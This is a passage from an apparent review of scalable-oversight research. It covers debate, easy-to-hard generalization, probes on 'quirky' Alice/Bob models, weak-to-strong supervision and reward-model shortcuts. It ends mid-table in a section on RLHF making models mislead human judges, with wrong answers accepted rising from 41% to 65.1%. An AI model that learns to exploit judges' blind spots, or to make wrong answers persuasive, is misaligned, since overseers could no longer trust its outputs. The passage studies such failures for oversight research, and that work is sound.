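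Bowkis and colleagues list several reasons to expect such connections. AI researchers that are copies of one model have the same training, human reviewers share biases, and studies borrow one another's methods. Some connections are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others may involve a whole group of studies even though no two of them seem related.

But correlated mistakes do less harm than independent ones when a conclusion needs all 10 parts to be right. If mistakes are independent, each part is another chance to fail, so a judge who is right on 95% of parts gets all 10 right only 60% of the time. If the mistakes always occur together, the judge gets all 10 right 95% of the time. Correlation is dangerous when the parts are meant to back each other up, as the ten safety studies are. It is therefore less of a problem for the kind of chain of deductions that debate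 was designed for than for a conclusion supported by separate pieces of evidence.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. One debater splits a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the second debater doesn't have to identify the exact step that fails. But a year later, Bowkis and colleagues still thought that no existing method dealt satisfactorily with uncertainties that depend on each other. They suggested that techniques from engineering safety for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another might help.

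Another reply is that a debater might exploit one judge's blind spot but fail to persuade a jury of people with different blind spots. Carro and colleagues tested this too, by grouping human judges and taking a majority vote after the debate. The vote was right 62.5% of the time, and 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more. Three judges who were each right 61.3% of the time and made independent mistakes would produce a correct majority about 67% of the time. The simple majority fell a little short of that, perhaps because the judges tended to make the same mistakes, but the sample is too small to be sure. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer made no difference.

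Panels of AI judges gave a clearer result. When all seven judges were copies of one model, discussion left their accuracy about the same or slightly lower. When the seven came from a mixture of models and had different assigned personas, discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of copies, outnumbered judges who were right changed their answers more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong. In mixed panels, the reverse was true. This supports both the defenders' case for diverse juries and the objection, since seven judges with the same blind spots were no better than one.

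A method that works now may stop working as the gap in skill between overseer and system grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, by Engels and colleagues (2025), compared debate with three other contests between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, including one in which the overseer looks for a hidden weakness in code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate of the four when the gap in skill was held fixed, but every method's success rate fell as the stronger system improved. Researchers therefore have to measure again, for each new system, which cases a person can verify with help.

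## Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

Besides helping judges with cases that people can't verify, developers can leave those cases out of training. They train a model only on questions that people can label reliably, and hope that what it learns carries over to the rest. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization, and experiments on it measure something close to the carry-over that the correction model depended on.

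They also test the claim about shortcuts. If easy labels taught a model only a shortcut that works on easy questions, its accuracy should fall sharply on hard ones. For example, a model might learn from simple word problems to add up all the numbers it sees. That rule works for counting apples in two baskets but not for calculating a discounted price, so harder problems would expose it. They wouldn't expose a shortcut that works equally well on easy and hard questions. If the right option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest at both levels, a model that picks the longest option will appear to generalize well.

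### How much easy labels recover

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared three versions of the same model on hard questions. One had seen no examples, one had seen easy examples, and one had seen hard examples with correct labels. The supervision gap recovered is the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy examples also provide:

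supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

Each term is accuracy on the hard questions. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 80% after training on hard questions and 77% after training on easy ones, the recovery is 27/30, or 90%. The model trained on easy questions still gets 23% of the hard questions wrong, but training on hard ones would have lowered that only to 20%.

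Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways. Six reflect people's view of a question: its school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking it requires, its length, the length of its answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how poorly smaller language models predict the right answer. The main model was Llama-2-70b, which Meta released in 2023. The researchers either put eight or ten examples in its prompt or trained it on 160. These are some of the results with examples in the prompt:

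| Test | Easy examples | Hard questions | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| Science and mathematics (MMLU) | High school | College | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% | −21% to 165% |
| Word problems (GSM8k) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |

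Easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. (The figure exceeds 100% when easy examples work better than hard ones.) But only the school science estimate is precise. The others have wide intervals, partly because the gap can be small. On MMLU questions of all levels, ten examples raised the model's accuracy only from 48% to 57%, so a three-point error in one score can shift the estimated recovery by about 33 percentage points. The main evidence for strong recovery is therefore that the estimates are similar across tests, difficulty measures and model sizes.

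The easier the examples were compared with the test questions, the less of the gap they recovered. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%. Still, 57% is hard to explain if the examples taught a rule that works only for easy questions. If the model had learned to answer like a typical eight-year-old, third-grade examples should have made it worse at college science.

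Ten examples are too few to teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model acquired earlier, when it learned to predict large amounts of text. The examples seem to do more than show the model the test's format, because results varied with the difficulty of the questions in the prompt even when the format stayed the same. But if the examples draw out existing knowledge, the experiments show more about how to get a capable model to use what it knows than about which rule a model learns when it has to acquire a skill from the labels.

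Training on hard questions also has a drawback, since people often label them incorrectly. In a simulation with the MMLU questions, Hase and colleagues assumed hard questions were mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy questions gave better accuracy on hard questions than training on hard ones did. Real mistakes could do more damage than these simulated ones if they are systematic.

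### An evaluator that learned from easy mathematics

Checking a solution is often easier than writing one, so the ability to check might carry over from easy problems to hard ones better than the ability to solve. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, and trained an evaluator on solutions to the easy problems only. The evaluator learned to judge whether each step of a solution was correct and, in some versions, whether the final answer was correct too. They then used it to guide a second model on problems of every level.

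One way to use an evaluator is weighted voting. The model writes many solutions, and each counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the evaluator's score. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while two give 15 and score 0.8 each. A majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 1.6 to 0.6. Weighted voting beat majority voting in the experiments, and its advantage was larger on the hard problems. An evaluator that had learned only to recognize good solutions to easy problems shouldn't have helped there.

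The evaluator had weaknesses. Picking the solution it scored highest worked less well than weighted voting, and Sun and colleagues suggest this may come from optimising too hard against the evaluator's scores. A wrong solution can be picked if the evaluator overrates it enough to give it the highest score, but to win a vote it has to outweigh all the solutions that reached a different answer.

The evaluator was less useful as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues used two common algorithms, PPO and DPO, on a model with 7 billion parameters:

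| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO, evaluator's rewards at all levels | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO, evaluator's rewards at all levels | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |
| PPO, correct final answers at all levels, no evaluator | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% |

The 34.0% was slightly higher than the previous best for a comparable model, 33.0%, which used training data from every level. But nearly all the improvement was on easy problems. Judging from the averages, the test had about 262 hard problems, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% is about three more correct answers. With DPO, the model got about 11 fewer right than before. A misleading evaluator might explain that fall, but accuracy on hard problems also fell slightly when the model was trained on correct answers to them. These problems may simply have been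 too difficult for a model of this size.

Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit in programming from choosing among solutions. They trained an evaluator on introductory problems, then used it to pick the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. The chosen programs completely solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% when the model wrote a single program.

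More recent work with reinforcement learning also found that easy problems can be enough. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) trained small models on the same kind of competition problems and tested them on those with numerical answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% after training on levels 1 to 3, 39.0% after training on all five levels, and 44.6% after training on GSM8k's simpler school word problems. On the hardest algebra problems, the model trained on word problems scored 27.3%, while one trained on the competition problems scored 21.7%. A 3-billion-parameter model also did best after training on word problems, but a 0.5-billion-parameter model did worst after that training.

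### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They measured difficulty by how language models perform and ignored what people think of a question. For each of six benchmarks, they took the results of more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and fitted a formula from educational testing:

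P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit more able has a 73% chance. Fitting the formula gives each question a difficulty score and each model an ability score. Wrong answer keys could make some questions look harder than they are, but the researchers checked the hardest tenth of GSM8k and found only five mislabelled questions.

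They then sorted each benchmark into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest, trained a model on one bin, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Models improved most on bins next to the one they had trained on, and improved less as the difference in difficulty grew. For example, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, did well on the neighbouring easy bins but much less well on those of medium difficulty or above. On some distant bins, trained models did worse than they had before training. On school science questions, there was almost no transfer in either direction, while on GSM8k there was a moderate amount for Qwen models but little for Llama models.

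### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty barely predict which questions are hard for models. Their hardest bin includes a third-grade science question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving (it speeds up), while their easiest bin includes a college question about classifying an enzyme. Questions that people call easy therefore include many that are hard for models, so the easy examples that Hase and colleagues used probably covered a much wider range of difficulty for models than a single bin does.

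Many people could correct a model's mistake about the rolling ball, so failure in the hardest bin is often visible. Human measures of difficulty are more relevant to the claim about shortcuts, because that claim is about what people can judge. But a school grade is still an imperfect measure, since it reflects how hard a question is to answer, and checking an answer may be easier.

The size of the gap in difficulty between training and test examples also matters. Hase and colleagues mostly compared two broad groups, whereas Kordi and colleagues could train on the easiest tenth and test on the hardest. The studies agree on the direction of the effect, since Hase and colleagues also saw recovery fall when they replaced eighth-grade training examples with third-grade ones.

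A less obvious difference is the starting point. Llama-2-70b was a base model, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. It solved only 4.8% of GSM8k problems without examples and 56.2% with eight, so almost any sensible examples would have helped it. Kordi and colleagues used models that developers had already trained to answer questions, and compared each with its own earlier score. An invented case shows how much this can matter:

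| | Before training | After easy training | After hard training | Gap recovered | Change from easy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 30% | 35% | 83% | +25 points |
| Instruction-trained model | 32% | 30% | 35% | −67% | −2 points |

After training on easy questions, both models reach the same accuracy on hard ones, but that result looks like a success for one model and a failure for the other.

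Further training can also harm a model that already works well, however easy or hard the examples are. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the answers or solutions supplied with one mathematics benchmark, every model did worse, so they had to replace the solutions with ones the models had written themselves. A drop below the starting score is therefore weak evidence that the easy examples taught a misleading rule.

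On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest bins of questions also got worse at the easiest ones. This looks more like a general loss of accuracy on questions unlike the training data than a tendency to fail on hard questions.

### Longer problems and unfamiliar forms

Test questions can differ from the training data in form as well as difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) compared the two. Their planning problems list the steps of a task, how long each takes and which must come before which. The model has to find the shortest possible total time when any number of steps can happen at once, which is the length of the slowest chain of steps that must be done in order. Each problem appeared in ordinary language, as a graph (a list showing which step leads to which)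 and as computer code.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen models on 802 simpler problems and tested them on more complex ones in the same form. Accuracy on the complex problems rose with every training method except the most basic, which used final answers without reasoning. But the benefit mostly disappeared when the researchers gave the models the same problems in a different form. Models trained on the problems as graphs or code showed little or no reliable improvement in ordinary language, and some got worse.

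Lin and colleagues give an example about going fishing for the first time:

- drive to the shop (10 minutes)
- compare fishing poles (30 minutes)
- buy a pole (5 minutes)
- buy bait (5 minutes)
- drive to the lake (20 minutes)
- rent a boat (15 minutes)

The instructions allow buying the pole and the bait at the same time, so the correct answer is 80 minutes. A model trained on graphs added up all the times and answered 85. This shortcut works when every step must wait for the one before it, but fails when two steps can overlap.

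Most readers can find this mistake, but would probably find the same problem harder to check as a list of numbered nodes. So the model had learned the task in a form that is awkward for people, but used a shortcut in a form that is easy for them. This is nearly the opposite of what the claim predicts, though a few examples can't show how many of the model's errors came from the shortcut.

The graph training still helped as preparation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on graphs and then on ordinary language scored 78.2% on the ordinary-language problems, compared with 69.8% for one trained for the same number of steps on ordinary language alone. But its score fell to 57.3% when the researchers rewrote the problems in African American Vernacular English. The plans were the same, and a speaker of the dialect could check them just as easily.

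Easy-to-hard experiments may therefore be too encouraging if the cases people can't check also look different from the training data. A 12-step plan is much more like a 5-step plan than a question about the safety of a future AI system is like a homework problem.

### What a low score on hard questions can mean

As in other tests of the claim, the hard questions here have known answers. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to cases where reliable labels are almost impossible to get, such as unsolved scientific questions. An answer key written by experts can expose a model that imitates a poorly informed person, but it can't expose one that imitates those experts, because the model's answers would match the key.

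The models' training data may also have included the known answers. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues could rule this out, and a model that has memorized the answer to a college question can get it right without generalizing. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing on research finished after a model's training data ends, so that researchers would know the results but the model couldn't have trained on them.

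A model may do badly on hard questions because it lacks the ability to answer them. *POPE* (2026) mixed 256 easy problems with 256 hard ones during reinforcement learning, in the hope that progress on the easy problems would help the model solve the hard ones. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but then levelled off below a model trained on the hard problems alone. A problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. A model that could solve a problem but usually followed a bad rule might be expected to succeed at least once in 32 attempts, so the result suggests that the easy problems failed to teach a skill.

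Comparing training on easy questions with training on hard ones helps separate the two explanations. Suppose a model trained on easy questions gets 90% of them right but only 40% of the hard ones. If training on hard questions raises its accuracy on hard questions only to 42%, the easy labels caused few of the errors. If it raises that accuracy to 85%, the easy labels left something out, but this could be a fact or a skill.

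The errors themselves can be more informative. An answer of 85 minutes for the fishing trip is what a model would give if it added up the times, whereas a confused model could have given many other wrong totals. Such patterns are easier to recognise when researchers have designed the test so that following a known cue leads to a wrong answer.

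## Experiments that set a misleading cue against the truth

By controlling the cue, researchers can tell whether a model's errors come from a shortcut or from a lack of knowledge. They take questions with known answers, make the cue point to the wrong answer in some of them, and check whether the model makes more errors on those questions.

### A professor's opinion and the right answer

Canavan and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on methods designed for questions that people can't answer. Some of the methods use no labels (unsupervised elicitation), and others use labels only for much easier questions. Both kinds try to get a model to separate true statements from false ones using what it has already learned from reading large amounts of text.

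The main test used school word problems from GSM8K. Each problem came with a correct solution and an incorrect one. The methods had to pick the correct one using Llama 3.1, a model Meta released in 2024, without any written reasoning. The researchers then added one of three cues, which favoured one of the two solutions at random:

- a sentence saying that a professor had given the same answer as that solution
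- extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops in that solution
- past or future tense in that solution instead of the present

With the professor's opinion as the cue, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. With the punctuation cue, it stayed within 5 points of its original level for most methods, and with the tense cue, within 2 points. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion stands out more in the model's internal processing.

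A drop in average accuracy can hide a much larger drop in the cases where the professor is wrong. Suppose a method normally picks the right solution 80% of the time. With the professor added, it follows the professor in a third of cases and is as accurate as before in the rest.

| | Professor right | Professor wrong | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the professor | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follows the professor a third of the time | 87% | 53% | 70% |

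Accuracy falls by 27 points where the professor is wrong, but gains where the professor is right hide part of this.

Contrast-consistent search, one of the unsupervised methods, might find the professor's opinion instead of the truth because of the kind of pattern it looks for. It takes two versions of each claim, one ending in "True" and the other in "False", and records the model's internal activity for both. It looks for a pattern in that activity that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. Truth fits this description because exactly one version is right, but so does the professor's opinion, because the professor agrees with exactly one version. The method uses no labels that could distinguish the two patterns.

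Somebody who can work through the problem doesn't need the professor's opinion, but somebody who can't do the mathematics would probably trust it too. Few people would choose a solution for its exclamation marks. The professor's opinion, the most damaging of the three cues, was therefore also the one people are most likely to rely on, though three cues are too few to establish a pattern. It is also the most natural of the three, since people do mention experts' opinions when they ask a chatbot something, although a real professor would not be wrong about school mathematics half the time, as this one was.

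Another test used a cue that was already in the data: whether political statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, leaned left or right. This leaning was unrelated to the statements' accuracy. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning better than the accuracy. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, most methods' answers still matched the leaning better, and the only exceptions were methods that combined many simple classifiers.

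Missing knowledge could explain part of this result. A model can recognise a left-wing statement from its wording, but it may lack the information to tell whether a claim about a state budget is accurate, which would leave it little to use except the leaning. This explanation fits the word problems less well, because the same methods did better on them before the professor was added. A fact-checker could verify many of the political statements with some research, but a judge who believes whatever their own side says would also rely on political leaning.

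### Why these failures could go unnoticed

Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the right answers. Developers would use such methods when they don't have the answers, for example to detect an AI system breaking the law in a way people wouldn't notice. A method might do well when they test it on an ordinary benchmark, then fail on real cases that contain a more salient cue. Canavan and colleagues call such failures silent because nothing in the method's output would reveal them.

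Checking how confident the answers are wouldn't necessarily help. In another experiment, the researchers mixed solutions to word problems with political opinions, such as views on gun rights, which have no factually correct answer. A good method would score the solutions confidently and the opinions uncertainly. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones fairly well, but all of them scored the opinions about as confidently as the solutions.

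As with the red herrings in the economics problems, someone who suspected a particular cue could test for it without knowing any right answers. In the invented example, they could switch which solution the professor supports and count how many of the method's choices change. A third would change, which is exactly how often the method follows the professor.

Rare cases are another problem. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could tell ordinary sequences of computer commands from ones that download and run malware. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, almost no method scored above 0.75 on AUROC, here the probability of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. The exception, a classifier trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, scored 0.87 with the larger version of Llama 3.1 but 0.67 with the smaller one. Training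 on easy labels can therefore work for a very different task, though not reliably.

Combining easy labels with unsupervised training sometimes helped, as did combining many classifiers, but neither worked consistently. The experiments used only prompting and small classifiers fitted to the model's internal activity, and didn't include methods that train the model itself further.

### Finding the right answer in a model that gives the wrong one

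Earlier experiments with such classifiers had given more hopeful results. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". They made 96 of these quirky models from eight language models and 12 sets of questions. Each set had its own rule for Bob's answers:

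| Question | When the model says yes for Bob |
|---|---|
| Is this the correct sum? | The result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Does the first sentence contradict the second? | The second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never" |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's most populous city |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | It lies east of the Greenwich meridian |

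The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true answers from false ones. In the most important test, they trained a probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then used it to judge answers to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can check some easy cases in which the model is truthful, but need to know about hard cases in which it isn't.

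The labels in this test fit two rules, as in the argument about the direct translator and the human simulator. On Alice's questions, the right answer is also the one the model is about to output, so a probe could learn to detect either. The right answer and the model's output differ only on Bob's questions.

The probes mostly learned to detect the right answer. The best kind of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels and 0.87 for one trained on correct labels for Alice. It recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores, and 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones. Probes tended to recover more of the gap when the original model was more capable.

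This counts against the pessimistic view that a classifier trained on easy, trustworthy cases will fail on cases people can't check. The labels fit the truth and the model's next answer equally well, but the probes mostly found the truth. The model's errors were also systematic, because it followed a definite rule whenever Bob appeared.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the result depended on which layer the probe was applied to. Probes on the middle layers tracked the truth best, while some probes on later layers tracked what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where the probe worked nearly as well as at any other layer on questions like the training ones. Developers could use this rule in practice because it requires no labels for Bob.

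Unsupervised probes did worse. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when they used all the questions. Such methods are appealing because they can learn from questions nobody can label, but here adding those questions lowered recovery. This fits the later results with the professor, since more varied questions give a method more patterns to find besides truth.

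The experiment also favoured the probes because Mallen and colleagues trained the models on correct labels for Alice's hard questions as well as her easy ones, to make sure that the models had learned the answers. Developers wouldn't have those labels for questions that nobody can answer, and a model that had never been trained to give the right answer might represent it less clearly. Most of the models had also learned Bob's mistakes through a small adjustment to their weights. When the researchers adjusted all the weights instead, the best probe's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

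The name "Bob" is an artificial cue that people don't share, because nobody judges a sum by the name next to it. Some of Bob's rules are more natural. Models had learned from real data to treat negation words as a sign of contradiction, and the probes recovered up to 86% of the gap on that rule. People are most likely to share the rule about capitals, since many would guess that the largest city is the capital. But the models had trouble learning that rule, so scores with and without it were too close to give a meaningful result. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about arbitrary mistakes, but very little about the mistakes a poorly informed person would make.

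### Learning from a supervisor who makes mistakes

The claim holds almost by definition when the shortcut is to copy a judge's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this case by using a small language model, the supervisor, in place of the human judge. They trained the supervisor on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family, the student, on those labels. As in the easy-to-hard experiments, they measured success by the share of a gap recovered, here the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would recover none of this gap.

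Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. In the most extreme pairing, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap on a typical language task. On comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward model, students usually recovered only about 10%.

Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found that a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80, at least 10 of those agreements must be on questions the supervisor got wrong.

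But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble reproducing other models' errors, at least with limited training data. Adding a training term that reinforced the students' own confident answers reduced the copying further and raised the share recovered in the most extreme pairing from about 25% to nearly 80%.

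How much a student improves on its supervisor also depends on the kind of errors in the labels. In a simplified experiment with science questions, the researchers compared two equally accurate sets of labels. Students became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but improved little on their supervisor when they had all the information needed to reproduce the errors exactly.

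Burns and colleagues then made it trivial for the student to copy the supervisor. They added a sentence to each question giving the supervisor's answer, and asked the student for its own. The labels always matched the supervisor's answer.

| Average share of the gap recovered | Original tasks | Supervisor's view in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 20% | 0.2% |
| Training that encourages confidence | about 80% | 4.6% |

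If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 90%, recovering 0.2% of the gap would give the student a score of 60.06%. We would expect this from a student that just repeats the supervisor's view, and the supervisor would accept all of that student's errors. The supervisor's opinion matched every training label, so training rewarded the student for following it, whereas Canavan's professor was right only by chance.

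This is the clearest case of a shared cue among these experiments, but it is artificial, because a person's view isn't usually written next to the question. Burns and colleagues worry that future models may not need to see it, because they will have read enough human writing to predict what people would say. Their student models had never been trained to predict what small language models would say, so the finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes may not hold when the supervisors are human. The students had probably also read material related to many of the tasks during their original training, which would have made good results easier to get.

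Students and supervisors can do better together when they know different things. Goel and colleagues used this idea of complementary knowledge to study how a student that scores 60% could learn from a supervisor that scores 70% and end up at 75%. Suppose they answer 100 questions. If their knowledge overlaps only as much as chance would predict, both are right on 42 and at least one is right on 88, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. If all 60 of the student's right answers are among the supervisor's 70, the two together are right on only those 70.

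Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, later studied supervisors whose mistakes come from a cue in their own training data. One example is telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. The supervisor learns from labelled pictures, then labels new ones for the student. Both sets include some pictures of an animal in an unusual place.

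In their mathematical model, a student with enough labels always outperforms its supervisor if the fraction of unusual pictures is the same in both of their training sets. If the fractions differ, the student may not outperform its supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between the fractions grows. For example, if 5% of the supervisor's pictures are unusual, the squared difference is 0.0025 when 10% of the student's are, and 0.2025, or 81 times as large, when half are.

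This matters for the claim about shortcuts if the cases people can't check contain more divergence cases than the ones people learned from. A supervisor's habits would then mislead it more often on the new cases it has to label. The result comes from a simple regression model in which the supervisor and the student could both in principle represent the right answer, but experiments with real classifiers also supported it. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about consistently improved it, and nobody had to identify the unusual cases first.

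The supervisor model, which supplied the labels, can pass on the background as a cue to the student. The supervisor can't check the resulting errors, but a person can easily see them, because most people would still recognise a cow in a desert.

### From instructions people can check to ones they can't

A developer might train a reward model on requests such as writing a healthy grocery list and hope that it can also judge responses to a request to make major advances in AI safety. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of datasets to represent this kind of change. For each pair, they trained a reward model on one dataset and tested whether it chose the better of two responses in the other.

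Some pairs were just very different. After training on Python programming, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B (Meta, 2023) judged answers about American history with 84% accuracy. It also did well on many other large changes of subject or difficulty, as one would expect if it had learned what following an instruction means.

Other pairs of training and test sets were designed to reveal reliance on a particular cue. In one, the better responses were always shorter in training but always longer in the test. In another, training used ordinary requests, while the test offered the responder a reward, such as $100, for disobeying. In a simplified version, the responder is asked to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, and is told that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often preferred the disobedient response. They also tended to prefer accurate answers when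 the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones.

Clymer and colleagues found that the reward model's choices resembled those of a much simpler rule, choosing the response that was more predictable to the original language model. The reward model's choices matched this rule on 70% of test examples, but it chose the better response on only 66%. The researchers couldn't establish why its choices resembled the rule's. If the reward model had learned the rule from its training examples, it should have followed the rule more closely when the rule worked well in training, but they found only a weak relationship.

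Few of these failures came from a lack of ability. When the researchers trained the model on up to 650 examples like those in the test, it did very well on most of the datasets. Larger models did better when the subject changed a lot, but on average they did no better on the tests for particular cues.

Methods that read the model's internal activity did somewhat better than ordinary training, but the best of them was still close to chance or worse on 6 of 15 especially difficult pairs. Clymer and colleagues chose those 15 partly because ordinary training had failed on them, so the results don't show how often such failures occur in general. They still make the Alice and Bob results look less reassuring, because a method that reads one kind of model well may not work on other tasks.

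Most readers can see that an answer in capitals breaks an instruction not to use them, so they can check these errors, and the cue that misleads the model does not mislead them. Some of the other tests used popular misconceptions and flattery, which can also mislead a human judge. Many examples came from ChatGPT, and few real users offer a model money to disobey. The tests are better evidence that a model can score well on an unfamiliar subject while relying on a shortcut than that people would miss the resulting errors.

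### Correcting one cue and strengthening another

If people correct a model's reliance on a cue they have noticed, the model may start relying more on one they haven't. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with models that had to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country ones, such as trucks. They pasted a picture of each car onto a city or country background and put another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time, and both were misleading in only 1 picture in 400.

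They then tried to remove the model's reliance on the background, the object or both. These results are for one standard method, which gives more weight to the groups of pictures the model does worst on. Each figure is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with pictures like the training ones.

| Cue the researchers corrected | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
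|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the accuracy drop from a misleading object, and correcting for the object doubled the drop from a misleading background. With four methods, the drop from the uncorrected cue grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. Anyone who tested only the corrected cue would miss this increase and think the problem was nearly solved.

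Correction can therefore make errors more common in cases nobody corrected. However, when both cues were misleading, correcting either one reduced the drop in the last column by more than 10 points, even though the model relied more on the other cue.

The errors also moved from a known cue to an unknown one, but people can still check them, since anyone who can tell a truck from a sedan can see the mistakes. The extra reliance on the remaining cue would support the claim about shortcuts only if people were worse at judging the cases where that cue fails. That could happen if developers corrected every cue they could recognise as misleading and left the ones that also misled them, but neither cue in this experiment misleads people.

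Li and colleagues also developed a method that reduced all three drops to between 2 and 6 points. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of cue and combines the layers' outputs, so someone still has to know which kinds of cue to include.

The pasted cars are artificial, so the researchers looked for similar effects in ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark with Chinese characters, apparently from carton factories. Models had learned this cue without anyone planting it. When the researchers added a similar watermark to test pictures of cartons, a standard model recognised 40 percentage points more of them. Adding the watermark to all the test pictures lowered that model's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. But the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so much of the drop may have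 come from the watermark disrupting the pictures in other ways.

There was less evidence that correcting one natural cue strengthened another. When the researchers trained a model to rely less on texture, for example, the watermark improved its recognition of cartons by 36 percentage points, up from 30. The ImageNet test set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference is three pictures.

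## Training a model on human approval

People accept many wrong answers, perhaps only because the questions are hard. Training a model on human approval could also change its errors so that the same judge misses more of them. Researchers can test for this by showing judges the model's answers from before and after the training and comparing how many of the wrong ones they accept.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three ways to score an answer:

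- its correctness, which an answer key or a full set of tests can establish
- the verdict of a person with limited time
- the training reward, an automatic substitute for that person, since asking people about every answer during training would cost too much

If the automatic reward has the same weaknesses as human judgement, answers that exploit it should also persuade people.

### The same judges, before and after

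In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two models. In the programming task, a small coding model had to solve a problem in Python. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

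The 35 judges for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with experience in Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

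| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Change in all answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
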